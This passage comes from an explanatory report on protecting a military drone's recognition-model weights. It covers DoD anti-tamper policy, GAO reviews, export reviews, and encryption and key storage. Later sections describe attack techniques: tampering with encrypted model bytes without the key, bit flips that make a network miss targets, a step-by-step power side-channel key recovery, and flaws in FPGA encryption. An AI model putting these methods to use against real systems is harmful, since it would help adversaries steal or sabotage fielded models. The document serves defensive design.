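| Program manager and lead systems engineer | Identify the CPI, write the plan and get the protections designed and built |
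| The anti-tamper office in each service or agency | Manages anti-tamper budgets, security and execution for its own programs |
| Secretary of the Air Force, as Executive Agent | Issues technical guidance, compares plans across the department, and advises the milestone decision authority in writing on whether a plan is adequate |
| Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Sets anti-tamper policy and oversees the Executive Agent |
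| National Security Agency | Recommends technologies and tools, and confirms that encryption is as strong as the required level of anti-tamper |
| Milestone decision authority | Decides whether the program goes ahead, and accepts the risk that remains |

The directive's text still assigns the Under Secretary's role to the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, whose work the department has since divided between two new offices. A 2020 amendment transferred responsibility for the directive to one of them, Research and Engineering, without changing the old title in the text. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also approves the protection plans of programs whose milestones the Pentagon's top acquisition official decides. The services approve the plans for most other programs.

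The National Security Agency's check guards against a design in which one protection is much weaker than the others. For example, a drone case that can resist a laboratory for two years adds very little protection if a flaw in the encryption exposes the weights in a week.

The Executive Agent's written opinion is only advice, and the milestone decision authority may approve a weak plan. Woods noted that cost, schedule and performance drive this official's decisions. Anti-tamper tends to worsen all three, since it costs money, takes time to test, and adds weight and heat. An official under pressure to deliver drones by a deadline therefore has good reasons to accept a lot of risk on a secret that may never get out. There is still a case for leaving the decision with this official, because delivering a drone two years late to give it excellent anti-tamper also harms the army, and somebody has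 to weigh that harm against the risk to the secret.

### Independent evaluation

The plan describes what the engineers meant to build, so the milestone decision authority can't judge the drone's protections from it alone. The Department of Defense's directive therefore requires the services and agencies to evaluate the protections independently of the program. The evaluators check whether the finished protections meet both the program's requirements and the department's. The Executive Agent writes the guidelines for these evaluations and manages their resources.

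According to Woods, experts review the final design as built into the system, and the program gets their report and a summary memo to support the decision about risk. The public documents don't describe the tests, but for the drone the experts would presumably try to read the weights from a working unit.

"Program-independent" means only that the evaluators don't belong to the program. They may still belong to the same service, which has an interest in fielding its drones. That makes them closer to a company's internal auditors than to outside inspectors. However, they have security clearances and access to the design, and few outsiders have either.

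The arrangement can also fail when a program doesn't ask for the review. When GAO examined practice in 2008, a team drawn from across the department was supposed to verify each program's techniques, but one program office had never coordinated with the team and didn't know what anti-tamper resources were available. Testing is also expensive. An office in GAO's earlier review estimated that protecting two technologies would cost $87 million, half of it for testing the techniques.

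### Horizontal protection when programs share a model

An adversary can learn about a critical technology from any one system that carries it unprotected. An intelligence official told GAO in 2004 that two services had used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. Anyone who took apart the unprotected system could have learned about both systems. The services eventually protected both, but the official thought it could happen again.

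The Department of Defense aims for horizontal protection, meaning a consistent level of protection for similar CPI in different programs. Its instruction requires services and agencies to enter their CPI, including any inherited from another program, in the Acquisition Security Database. They must also search the database when they compare their protection with that of other programs. The Executive Agent compares AT plans across the department and reports mismatches to the milestone decision authority. In the Air Force, that authority must then resolve any mismatches that affect programs outside its responsibility.

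Protection can be consistent without being identical, because exposure also matters under the instruction. The drone can have encrypted weights and a tamper sensor while the ground station has sentries, as long as the file isn't easier to get from the ground station.

This becomes difficult when many programs build on one model. Suppose the department trains a large recognition network, B, on its best imagery and gives it to four programs: the drone, a missile, a ship's camera system and the ground station. Each program fine-tunes B on different images, so its weights consist of B plus its own changes. Suppose also that B is secret and is CPI. If B were a public model, the programs would share no secret and each could protect its changes separately.

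If each of the four programs has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights to an adversary, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Each loss also does more damage, because an adversary with the missile's weights has a network closely related to the drone's, and camouflage that fools one may well fool the other. Both the exposure of B and the consequence of losing it therefore rise each time another program adopts it. The first program's assessment may have been right at the time but badly out of date by the fourth adoption, even though nothing on its own weapon has changed.

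To protect B consistently, the programs would have to reassess it together whenever another program adopted it, and either protect it well enough for the most exposed carrier or keep it off that carrier. A drone that the army expects to lose by the dozen could carry a smaller network trained separately on less sensitive images. That network would recognize fewer vehicles, but losing it wouldn't endanger the missile. The missile program might have to pay for new protections, or the drone program accept a worse network, for the sake of another program's weapon. Each program has its own budget and often its own milestone decision authority, so neither has much reason to volunteer.

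The database may not show that the programs share a model, because one office might list it as "target recognition software" and another as "vehicle detection algorithm". Comparing the files' digital fingerprints wouldn't help, because fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights to 8 bits changes the fingerprint completely. The rule on inherited CPI should catch B, but only if the office that trained it listed it as CPI and the drone office knows where its network came from. That requires someone to keep a record of which models were derived from which.

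### What GAO found in practice

Most of the detailed public evidence on how programs carry out anti-tamper policy comes from two old GAO reviews, from 2004 and 2008. In 2004, GAO gathered information from 17 programs, 12 of which reported critical technologies, and studied six in depth. In 2008, it held structured interviews with seven of the 14 program offices it visited. Defense officials had pointed GAO to many of the programs. GAO did not evaluate in 2008 whether any program's protection was sufficient, so the reviews are better evidence about management than about how well the techniques work.

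Programs disagreed widely about what needed protecting. In GAO's first review, one manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another counted his whole system as a single critical technology, and the agency split it into about 15. Four years later, GAO found that the Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as CPI, while the Navy counted software as CPI and put hardware under a separate heading. A model's weights would presumably have been CPI for the Navy, while the Army's answer would have depended on how advanced they were.

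Anti-tamper also cost more than programs had budgeted, partly because most of them treated it as an added requirement without separate funding. Two programs in GAO's 2004 review put the increase at about 10 percent, one in unit cost and the other in its budget. A contractor asked another program for $35 million, but the program office rejected some of the proposed techniques and settled on $12.5 million. Anti-tamper still contributed to a six-month delay in that program, and the contractor estimated that it might add $3,372 to the price of each unit, an increase that would matter much more for a cheap drone than for a fighter aircraft.

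Starting anti-tamper work late made the problems worse. One team developed a protective coating without coordinating with the designers of the rest of the system, and found just before production that the coating caused malfunctions. Another program couldn't copy a similar program's techniques, so it tried a generic coating, which also made the system malfunction. A national laboratory's fix melted key components. The contractor then developed a new coating and other protections, which worked.

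By 2008 the hardest question was how much protection was enough. GAO spoke with five programs that had reached the stage of choosing a solution, and four had trouble deciding how much they needed. The Missile Defense Agency had built a model for weighing a technology's criticality against the risk of exploitation, but the Executive Agent and the services found it too long and complex to use. They were working on a replacement.

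The offices also lacked reliable estimates of the threat. One received several conflicting intelligence assessments and had to decide for itself which to believe. Without an accurate estimate of what the enemy's laboratories can do, an office may choose protections that are too weak or pay for more than it needs. The Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment group completed nothing for about six months in 2006, and one program waited six to nine months for its report.

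### What the department did about it

The department accepted four of the five recommendations GAO made in 2004. It objected to having experts centrally review every program's critical technologies, and proposed a standard process for identifying them instead. GAO replied that without a central view, the same technology could still be protected on one system and unprotected on another.

In 2008, GAO asked for departmentwide direction on how to apply the anti-tamper policy and better tools for program managers. The department rejected the first request because it was already updating its CPI policy. It agreed to the second and said it was drafting classified guidelines, which would set out how much protection to expect and help programs estimate the cost before Milestone B.

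GAO later closed three of the 2004 recommendations as implemented, including the one on central review. It credited the 2008 edition of Instruction 5200.39, which called for a database and for earlier identification of CPI. It closed two as not implemented. The department had paid for one study of how well generic techniques work but had no ongoing way to track their effectiveness, and it never prepared a formal case showing whether the anti-tamper organization had enough people and money.

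GAO closed both 2008 recommendations as implemented. It cited finished guidelines and a two-day course as evidence of better tools. Its evidence of departmentwide direction was a manual that the Department of Defense was still writing and expected to complete by October 2013. When the department reissued the instruction in 2015, it did not list that manual among the references. Formal departmentwide direction came only with the anti-tamper directive issued that year.

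Complaints from industry in 2022 suggest that some of the old problems outlasted the new policy. In Woods's slides, the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, objected that identification of CPI is often inaccurate and unrepeatable, and that programs don't get enough intelligence about threats to it. The same slide included a warning that protecting old technology takes money from new capability. Defense contractors have an interest in fewer requirements, but GAO had reported much the same problems with identification and intelligence 14 years earlier. In 2022, Pentagon working groups were trying to clarify the process, including how to take something off the CPI list.

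### Money and staff

In 2004, according to GAO, the Executive Agent had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year to carry out the policy and fund technology projects at the Air Force Research Laboratory. By the 2008 review, GAO counted four staff. Programs paid for most of their own anti-tamper protection, and the $87 million estimate for a single program was more than ten times the Executive Agent's annual budget.

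No reliable total for anti-tamper costs existed in 2004 because the Department of Defense had not systematically collected cost data across programs. Program officials told GAO that these costs were hard to separate from research, development and production costs.

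## Anti-tamper for exported systems

A foreign army that buys the drone owns it lawfully, keeps it for perhaps 20 years and maintains it with its own technicians. Soldiers who recover a crashed drone have one damaged unit and no manual, while a buyer with 40 drones also has spare parts, test equipment and repair instructions, and can sacrifice two or three drones in experiments. Fear of ruining the only specimen helps to deter a captor but hardly applies to a buyer.

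An exported system may be at risk even if the buyer has no wish to look inside. An ally's drone industry may want to study it, a technician can sell what he learns, and a friendly government can fall. Legitimate maintenance is also a problem, because a tamper switch under the lid trips for anyone who opens it, including a technician replacing a fan.

The Department of Defense's anti-tamper directive makes it policy to support sales to foreign governments and to use anti-tamper to keep them safe. It covers any export with CPI on the end item, and names four kinds:

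- foreign military sales, in which the US government buys the equipment and passes it on to the foreign government;
- direct commercial sales, in which the manufacturer sells to the foreign buyer under a US export license;
- international cooperative programs, in which countries develop a weapon together;
- excess defense articles, which come from existing American stocks.

The United States exports weapons mainly through foreign military sales and direct commercial sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. Excess equipment is harder to protect from tampering because its designers may never have expected it to be exported. A second-hand drone might also still carry the model weights and maps from its last American mission, and someone would have to replace them before the transfer.

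### From the letter of request to the shipment

Suppose an ally that has never owned this type of drone wants to buy 40 of them through foreign military sales, a program run by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA). Under *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of DSCA's sales manual, the reviews can start before the ally submits a written request. If the ally's senior procurement officials signal that a request is coming, US military staff in the country can prepare an assessment. It has to cover whether the ally can safeguard the drone, whether the ally trades arms with potential adversaries of the United States, and whether other countries sell something comparable.

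The assessment also has to cover repairs, because an ally that plans to fix circuit boards in its own depot will eventually want to open parts that the United States wants to keep sealed. It is better to learn about these repair plans before anyone designs the case.

The ally then sends its letter of request. According to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), the military department that owns the technology assigns the case to a specialist, such as a foreign disclosure officer, who looks for a policy or an earlier decision that covers it. This can take from a few days to a year, although long delays are rare. About 7,000 cases a year go through release review, and one official estimated that over 70 percent of them continue existing sales. The officer can approve those on precedent and send them to DSCA.

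The first sale of a new drone probably has no precedent, so it goes through specialized reviews in areas such as classified information, communications security, satellite navigation and missile technology. The committee that reviews stealth now also reviews anti-tamper. A single disapproval denies the request, but officials often try to change the product instead, for example by substituting another radio. They could also change the drone by loading different model weights.

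Reviewers can also add conditions, called provisos. According to Woods's 2023 slides, officials identify CPI twice, first during development and again through provisos that follow the letter of request. The State and Commerce Departments can also add provisos. A part that the program office left off its original list may therefore need protection in the export version.

A military department can't offer an ally a system containing critical program information (CPI) until the Anti-Tamper Executive Agent has approved the system's anti-tamper plan in writing. If no approved plan exists, the program office must submit one at least 60 days before the planned offer. The offer must include the cost of maintaining the anti-tamper measures, so the buyer helps pay for them.

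Testing of the protections must finish 60 days before the hardware leaves the country. The drones can't ship until the Air Force, as Executive Agent, has confirmed in writing that the results are satisfactory, which the directive requires it to do in coordination with the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. An ally may therefore agree to buy the drones before anyone knows whether the finished protections work, and a failed test would delay delivery.

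It is less clear how these rules apply to a retrained model that the United States sends to the ally two years later. The 60-day testing rule refers to hardware, and a model file isn't hardware. But the rule on written confirmation covers "components that contain CPI", and a file of weights could reasonably count as one.

The department is under pressure to do all of this faster. An executive order of April 2025 called for reform of foreign arms sales, and officials told GAO that by May 2026 they had completed 26 of 33 planned changes to the release process. Before the order, some reviews for Ukraine that would normally have taken a year took weeks, though staff worked a lot of overtime and put off other cases. State Department officials warned that hurrying these decisions could be dangerous. Faster committee decisions also wouldn't shorten the laboratory testing of a drone's protections.

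### Designing the export version early

A program office that learns late about a foreign sale may have to redesign a finished circuit board. In budget papers for fiscal 2015, the Department of Defense warned that putting off work on export versions raises costs, delays delivery and makes sensitive technology more likely to leak, because officials improvise sales during production. Woods wrote that a change in export plans should prompt a program to reassess its critical program information (CPI).

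Defense exportability features are design changes that make a weapon safer to sell. They include anti-tamper measures and what HigherGov's *Defense Exportability Program*, a commercial database's summary of the budget line, calls "capability differentials". With a capability differential, the export version does less. Engineers could easily prepare the drone for one by keeping the weights in a separate file, so that an export model can replace the American one without changing the rest of the software.

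The U.S. Congress created a pilot program for such features in section 243 of the fiscal 2011 defense authorization act. The program was originally authorized through 2015, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Seeks Extension Of Defense Exportability Features Initiative, Kendall Says*. The Department of Defense's *Defense Exportability Features* explains that Congress soon required contractors to pay at least half the cost, and later let the Secretary set a different share. It is reasonable for contractors to pay part of the cost because they stand to profit from foreign sales, but a company unsure of finding a foreign buyer may not want to.

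The pilot is now a permanent program under section 4067 of title 10, which Congress first enacted in 2018 under another number. The section, *Technology protection features activities*, still requires contractors to pay half the cost unless the Secretary finds good cause for another share. The law originally limited the work to a system's research and development phase, but Congress removed that limit in December 2024. A separate provision gives the department until December 2026 to revise its guidance so that program protection plans include a decision about exportability. The drone's office would then have to consider foreign buyers at about the time it chooses a computer board.

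The program aimed mainly to demonstrate that early design cuts costs and allows earlier sales, but its published accounts mostly describe studies and designs rather than measured savings. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Defense Exportability Program* lists seven systems for feasibility studies in fiscal 2012, including the Army's Ground Combat Vehicle and the Navy's Broad Area Maritime Surveillance drone. The Army later cancelled the vehicle, and Australia bought the drone, now called Triton. Neither outcome shows whether the early work saved money or sped up sales. The program's funding has been erratic. HigherGov lists $1.5 million for 2019, $55.3 million for 2022 and a request for $6.8 million for 2026.

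### Monitoring after delivery, and Afghanistan

Woods lists three things that protect a weapon's technology once it is outside American control: anti-tamper, security built into its software, and enhanced end-use monitoring. End-use monitoring means checking that a buyer uses and guards American equipment as promised. In the enhanced kind, used for especially sensitive items, American officials visit the buyer's storage sites, check the locks and guards, and count the items by serial number. DSCA has moved the list of items that need enhanced monitoring to a restricted website, so outsiders can't look up whether a given drone is on it.

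Inspectors can discover that a drone is missing or a seal is broken, but not that someone has copied the weights without leaving a trace, because all 40 drones will still be on their shelves. Encryption and tamper detection have to protect against such copying. A determined laboratory may eventually defeat those measures, but regular inspections make it harder for the laboratory to keep a drone for months without anyone noticing.

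Inspectors also need the recipient government to let them in. The United States lawfully supplied the Afghan security forces for years, and the Taliban took much of that equipment when the government collapsed in August 2021. In 2022 the Defense Department told Congress that it had provided $18.6 billion of equipment since 2005, of which $7.12 billion worth was still in the country after the withdrawal. The equipment that remained included nearly all of the Afghan forces' night-vision, surveillance, biometric and positioning equipment, about 42,000 pieces. American troops disabled 78 aircraft at Kabul airport before they left.

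The dollar total is a poor measure of lost secrets because much of the equipment was trucks and rifles, which contain little that an adversary doesn't already know. The case better illustrates the risk of relying on the owner to disable equipment. Troops could disable the aircraft at Kabul because they had physical access to them, but they couldn't disable equipment that Afghan units had already surrendered across the country.

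### Three ways to export a model

The United States could sell the ally the same weights that US forces use, sealed in a module that the ally can't open. It could instead train a separate model without the sensitive images, or sell a model that the ally can retrain on its own. The performance figures below are invented and are for detecting vehicles under camouflage nets.

| Export version | What it could reveal | Performance | Upkeep | Buyer's independence |
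|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights in a sealed module | The weights in American drones, if the seal fails | 95 percent | American depots repair the module and American staff retrain the model | Low |
| Separate model without sensitive images | A weaker model, and perhaps hints about what the Americans left out | 75 percent | The Americans train and test a second model | Moderate |
| Retrainable model | The starting weights and the training tools | Depends on the buyer's images and skill | The buyer labels images, retrains and tests | High |

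The sealed module suits an ally that will fight beside American forces, because both armies' drones will recognize the same vehicles. It also creates 40 more places from which an adversary could get the American weights. If one module's protection fails, the Americans have to replace the model in their own drones as well as the ally's. Sealing doesn't hide how the drone behaves, so someone can still build an imitation of the model from its outputs.

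It is safer to train the separate export model from public weights, using only images that the United States is willing to release, than to adapt the American network. Deleting that network's output for missile launchers, for example, gives weak protection because the earlier layers still contain whatever they learned from the secret images. A buyer who can read the weights could train a new output on a modest number of launcher photographs.

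A separate export network costs more, and the two networks may still share some weaknesses if they start from the same public model. But at 75 percent, the export network's weights probably aren't critical program information (CPI), so the ally could open and repair the computer.

A retrainable model requires even more openness, because the buyer normally needs access to all the weights to retrain it. The United States would therefore want to supply weights that are already public or whose loss would do little harm. The ally can then train the model on its neighbors' vehicles and terrain without sending secret images to the United States. Good images may make the model work better in the ally's own region than the American version would, but bad ones may ruin it, and the United States can no longer vouch for what the drone reports. Nothing prevents the ally from also training the model to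 find American vehicles.

Engineers can combine a sealed module with limited retraining. The module turns each picture x into a list of, say, 512 numbers, f(x), that describe what is in it. The buyer trains only the last step:

scores = A × f(x) + b

For ten types of vehicle, A and b together contain 5,130 numbers, few enough to train on a laptop, while the millions of weights that compute f stay sealed. However, if f gives the same output for two similar trucks, no choice of A and b will separate them. The module also has to give the buyer 512 numbers for each picture instead of a few scores, which would help anyone trying to imitate it.

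For most buyers, the separate model seems the best place to start because it does the least harm if the protections fail. The sealed module is easier to justify when the ally needs the extra 20 percentage points and the United States expects to replace the weights often.

### Why buyers dislike sealed systems

A buyer has good reasons to resist the sealed module. If it fails during a war, the ally may have to ship it to the United States and wait, and if the two governments quarrel, the United States can stop sending updates. The ally's engineers can test the drone against their own trucks, but they can't inspect the model to learn why it misses one or confirm that the module contains no hidden function. If a false alarm erases the weights, the buyer loses the use of the drone.

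Britain had a similar dispute with the United States over the F-35 fighter. In 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology it needed to operate and maintain them independently. The two governments reached an agreement that December. A smaller buyer has less leverage, but if the United States refuses, it may just buy a drone from another supplier that attaches fewer conditions.

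The United States seals the module mainly because it can't predict who will hold the drone in 15 years, or whom the buyer's technicians will work for. It also sells to several countries, and if they share a model, that model is only as secure as the least careful country keeps it. The buyers therefore have some interest in the seals too.

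## Encrypting stored models and guarding the keys

The sealed export module and the drone over enemy territory both depend on encrypting the model's weights. Engineers do this before loading the weights, and the drone decrypts them each time it starts. Anyone who removes the storage chip and copies it gets 50 megabytes of what looks like random noise.

Designers should assume that an adversary will obtain the encrypted model, so its protection depends on keeping the key out of the adversary's hands. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reverse-engineering hardware, found that most papers treat copying a programmable chip's configuration file as a routine first step.

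### From power-off to a loaded model

A switched-off drone keeps its software and its encrypted model in ordinary storage, which anyone with the right cable can rewrite. Its main chip also contains a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. In a well-designed system, the drone starts up like this:

1. The processor runs the fixed program first. Nobody can change this program, so an intruder can't replace it, but the manufacturer can't correct a mistake in it either.
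2. The fixed program copies the next piece of software, the boot loader, from storage and checks its digital signature. The program office made the signature at home with a private key. The drone holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. If the check fails, the chip stops.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system and the runtime software in the same way before starting them. Engineers call this chain of checks secure boot.
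4. The root of trust, meaning the hardware and fixed code that the rest of the device relies on, fetches or recalculates the decryption key. In better designs it passes the key straight to a decryption circuit, so that ordinary software can't read it.
5. The drone checks that the model file is authentic and decrypts it.
6. The weights go into working memory, and the accelerator can start on the first camera frame.

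Engineers can turn encryption and authentication on separately for each part of the software, according to *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design*, a tutorial from Xilinx, a chipmaker that AMD now owns. Xilinx generally recommends authenticating all of it. On the drone, the off-the-shelf runtime software isn't secret, so encrypting it gains little. It still needs authentication, because an altered version could copy the decrypted weights onto an unprotected memory card.

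### Why secrecy alone is not enough

Encryption stops people from reading a file, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from changing it in useful ways. One common method generates a long stream of unpredictable bytes from the key and combines each of them with one byte of the file:

c = p ⊕ k

Here p is the original byte, k is the byte from the stream, and c is the stored byte. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The drone recovers p by computing c ⊕ k.

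Suppose the model file contains the reporting threshold of 0.8, stored as 204 on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversary who knows where that byte is and what it contains can XOR the encrypted byte with 51 without the key. The drone then decrypts the byte as 255, which raises the threshold to 1.0. The network's score never passes 1.0, so the drone reports no vehicles, though it still flies normally.

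The same trick works on the weights. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, so 23 becomes −105. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) reported that networks tolerate random errors well but are highly vulnerable to a few well-chosen bit flips. Choosing those flips takes some knowledge of the weights. An adversary may have that knowledge if the program office started from a public model and retrained only the last few layers. He then knows most of the original bytes and can replace them with his own.

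An altered network might ignore one type of missile launcher or report trucks that aren't there. A captor who only wants to fly the drone again can replace its computer with his own, and no check on the old one will stop him. Tampering is a bigger danger on a drone that the Americans are still flying. Someone who spends an hour alone with it in a depot could change the model file, and the drone might pass its preflight tests and fail only against the vehicles he cares about.

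Authentication detects this because the signature no longer matches the altered file. Some systems instead use a message authentication code, a short check value computed with a secret key. The drone needs the same key to check the code, so anyone who extracts the key can forge models for every drone that uses it. A drone that checks signatures doesn't hold the key used to create them, so capturing it doesn't let anyone forge a signed model.

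Neither method detects an outdated file. Last year's model may have a well-known blind spot, but its signature is still valid, so the drone also needs a protected record of the lowest version number it will accept.

### A drone that has to unlock itself

A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody will find it by guessing. But the drone still has to store the key somewhere, so encryption only shrinks the secret from a 50-megabyte model to a 32-byte key. This helps because 32 bytes fit inside a chip and the drone can erase them much faster than a large file.

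A drone may have to restart by itself after a power fault, far from its operator and with its radio jammed, so it can't always wait for someone to type a passcode, as a phone can. Whatever unlocks the model then has to be on board, so whoever captures the drone captures that too. The captor may not even need to find the key, because turning on the drone will decrypt the model.

The drone's recorded imagery is easier to protect, because the drone doesn't have to read it back. The drone can encrypt its pictures with a public key while the private key stays at the air base. Someone who copies everything in the drone's storage still can't decrypt the pictures. The model's weights can't be protected this way, because the drone has to decrypt them to run the model.

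An office with many drones also has to decide whether they share a key. It can encrypt the model once, with a model key M, and then encrypt M separately for each drone i with that drone's own key Dᵢ:

stored model = Enc(M, weights)

Wᵢ = Enc(Dᵢ, M)

The 50-megabyte file is then the same on every drone, and only the small file Wᵢ differs.

*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who extracts a key from one chip can break every other chip that uses it. Giving each drone its own key helps less with a model, because the first successful attack reveals the weights that all the drones share, but it can still protect later versions. If the office picks a new key M and doesn't issue it to the captured drone, the adversary can't read updates he intercepts on their way to the others.

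### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to store the key is a row of microscopic fuses in the main chip. A programming machine permanently blows some of them, and the pattern of blown and intact fuses is the key. Fuses need no battery, which suits a weapon that may sit in a warehouse for ten years. However, the office can't easily change the key, and a laboratory can take as long as it needs to look for it.

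A chip can also keep the key in a small battery-backed memory. AMD's *Battery-Backed RAM Key* (2026) describes one that switches automatically from the main supply to the battery when the supply goes off. The chip can clear this memory, and AMD calls that ability valuable for responding to tampering. But if the battery runs down in the warehouse, the drone can't run its model until someone loads the key again.

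A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips, for example in the speed of their transistors, and a PUF measures some of them and turns the measurements into bits. The readings vary slightly with temperature and age, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so the system stores helper data to correct the errors.

In a simplified version, the factory wants the chip to reproduce a key bit of 1. It writes the bit five times and combines the result with five bits measured from the chip, say 10110:

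helper data = 11111 ⊕ 10110 = 01001

Later the chip measures itself again and reads 10100, which has one wrong bit. Combining this with the helper data gives 11101. Four of the five bits are 1, so the key bit is 1. Someone who steals only the helper data learns nothing about the key bit, because a key bit of 0 would produce the same helper data on a chip whose own bits were 01001.

Xilinx's *Secure Boot* explains that the PUF's output in the Xilinx design encrypts another key, and users can't read that output, according to a Xilinx application note (2021). AMD's *Using the PUF* (2025) says the helper data and the encrypted key are unique to each board, so the boot files work only on the board they came from. An adversary therefore can't copy the drone's storage onto an identical board and start it there. AMD also requires signature checks on any software that starts this way, which makes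 it harder for the adversary to load his own program and use the PUF to decrypt files.

The ground crew could instead load the key just before takeoff, into memory that is erased when the power fails. A crash that cuts the power then leaves the enemy with an encrypted file and no key. But a brief power fault in flight also erases the key, and the drone has to carry on without its recognition network. The crew also needs a device full of keys at the forward base, and that device becomes a target for theft.

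The last option is to split the key into two halves:

K = A ⊕ B

A stays on the drone and the operator sends B by radio. If B is random, A gives no information about K, and someone who intercepts B still needs A to recover K. The operator can send B again after a power fault, as long as the radio works, but has to know when to stop sending it, because a captor could switch the drone on and wait for B.

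| Where the key is | After a power loss | Captured while running | Captured while switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | The key survives and the drone restarts by itself | The weights are in working memory and the key is in the chip | The captor turns the drone on and it unlocks the model |
| Battery-backed memory | The key survives as long as the battery does | The weights are in working memory; the drone can clear the key if it detects tampering | As with fuses, unless the battery is dead or a battery-powered sensor has cleared the key |
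| PUF | The chip recalculates the key | The weights are in working memory; the chip may still hold the recalculated key | The chip holds no key, but recreates it when the captor turns it on |
| Loaded before the mission | The key is gone and the drone can't reload the model | The weights, and probably the key, are in memory until the power fails | The captor has only the encrypted file, unless traces remain in memory |
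| Split with the operator | The drone needs the operator's half again | The weights, and probably the whole key, are in memory | The captor has one half, which is useless unless the operator sends the other |

None of these choices protects weights that the drone has already loaded. They differ mainly in what a captor gets from a drone that has lost power. For a reconnaissance drone with a ground crew, loading the key before the mission looks best if the power supply is reliable. A missile that must fire within seconds after years in storage probably needs fuses or a PUF. Designers can also combine methods, with a PUF supplying A and the ground crew loading B.

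### How a key leaks through a side channel

Even a key that never leaves the chip can leak through a side channel, an unintended signal such as the chip's power use. *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025), a study of such attacks on programmable chips, explains that ordinary chips draw current only when their transistors switch. The amount of current therefore depends on the data.

A chip might combine one byte of the key, k, with a byte that the attacker chooses, d, and put the result in an eight-bit register that starts at all zeros. Each bit that changes from 0 to 1 draws a little current, and in this idealized example the attacker can count those bits exactly.

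With d set to zero, the attacker counts the 1s in k and finds three, which leaves 56 of the 256 possible values. He then sets only the first bit of d. If the count drops to two, the first bit of k is 1, and if it rises to four, the bit is 0. He finds the next six bits with six more readings and works out the last from the original count. That makes eight readings per byte, or 256 for the 32-byte key, instead of 10⁷⁷ guesses. Real measurements are noisy and must be repeated many times, but the attacker can still work on one small piece of the key at a time.

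One defense, called masking, mixes the key with fresh random numbers in every run so that the current no longer varies with the key. Masking takes extra computing power, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026), cites an earlier survey that found it impractical on the smallest microcontrollers, although secure boot still worked there. A very cheap drone might therefore be able to check its software but not hide its key from a laboratory.

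Designers can also change keys every few blocks of data, which gives an attacker fewer readings of each key. Or they can authenticate the file before decrypting it, which stops the attacker from choosing what the chip decrypts. The options depend on where the key is stored. For the chips in AMD's *DPA Solution Comparison* (2025), engineers combine frequent key changes with either authentication before decryption or a count of how often the chip loads its configuration. Authenticating first works with a key in fuses or battery-backed memory, but counting loads works only with a key in battery-backed memory.

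### Starbleed and other flaws in programmable chips

Most of the public evidence comes from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers configure after manufacture. The configuration file, called a bitstream, is usually encrypted. AMD's main FPGA types lose their configuration when powered off, so they must load and decrypt it at every start, much as the drone does with its model.

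In April 2020 Ender, Moradi and Paar published *The Unpatchable Silicon*, which describes a flaw they called Starbleed. It let them decrypt and alter encrypted bitstreams for Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips. Those chips made up a large part of the Xilinx FPGAs then in use, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020). The chips acted on parts of a bitstream before they had finished checking it, so an attacker could use an altered bitstream to expose the contents of a genuine one without extracting the key. The lesson given in course slides from TU Graz (2023) is "Authenticate well before use".

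Xilinx confirmed the finding a day after the researchers reported it in September 2019. The flaw was in the silicon, so only replacing the chip could remove it. Xilinx said the only proven form of the attack needed close physical access, and that its newer UltraScale chips were unaffected, according to Tech Monitor. It advised customers to add tamper protection that keeps attackers away from the chip, All About Circuits reported. The captor of a drone already has close physical access, though the need for it may reassure someone who runs a phone network. Other researchers later used a flaw in the Zynq-7000's boot loader to make the attack work on that chip, which Xilinx had considered resistant.

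The UltraScale chips had a different problem. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) warned that if a chip checked signatures but didn't require encryption, an attacker could load any bitstream without causing an error. AMD told customers to blow a fuse that makes encryption compulsory. A weapons program that relied on authentication alone, because its bitstream wasn't secret, would have been unprotected against this attack.

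Side channels can reveal the storage key. By 2016, academic teams had recovered bitstream keys from several Xilinx families, including the 7-Series, by measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues attacked bitstream encryption with optical equipment that engineers normally use to debug chips (*On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, 2017).

Optical methods have since gone further. 7-Series chips can regularly reread their own decrypted configuration to correct errors caused by radiation. *Leakback CRC* (Seifert, Paar and colleagues, 2026) shows that observing this rereading can reveal the full circuit design from an encrypted bitstream, but not data that changes while the chip runs. The attack would presumably expose a network's weights if engineers had built them into the fixed circuit design, but it might miss weights that the chip loads later as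 data.

In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), AMD credits a different team with reporting the same weakness. It answered that such an attack is outside the threat model for 7-Series chips, and recommended good physical security. On September 2, 2026, AMD published another advisory, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), about a researcher who had read decrypted configuration data from an Artix-7 chip while the chip was reconfiguring part of itself.

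AMD advised customers to "treat physical possession of the device as out-of-scope" for guarantees about the bitstream's secrecy. For riskier deployments, it suggested protective coatings and enclosures that respond to tampering. In effect, AMD was saying that the encryption in these chips won't protect a captured device by itself.

### Attacks that keep the key from being erased

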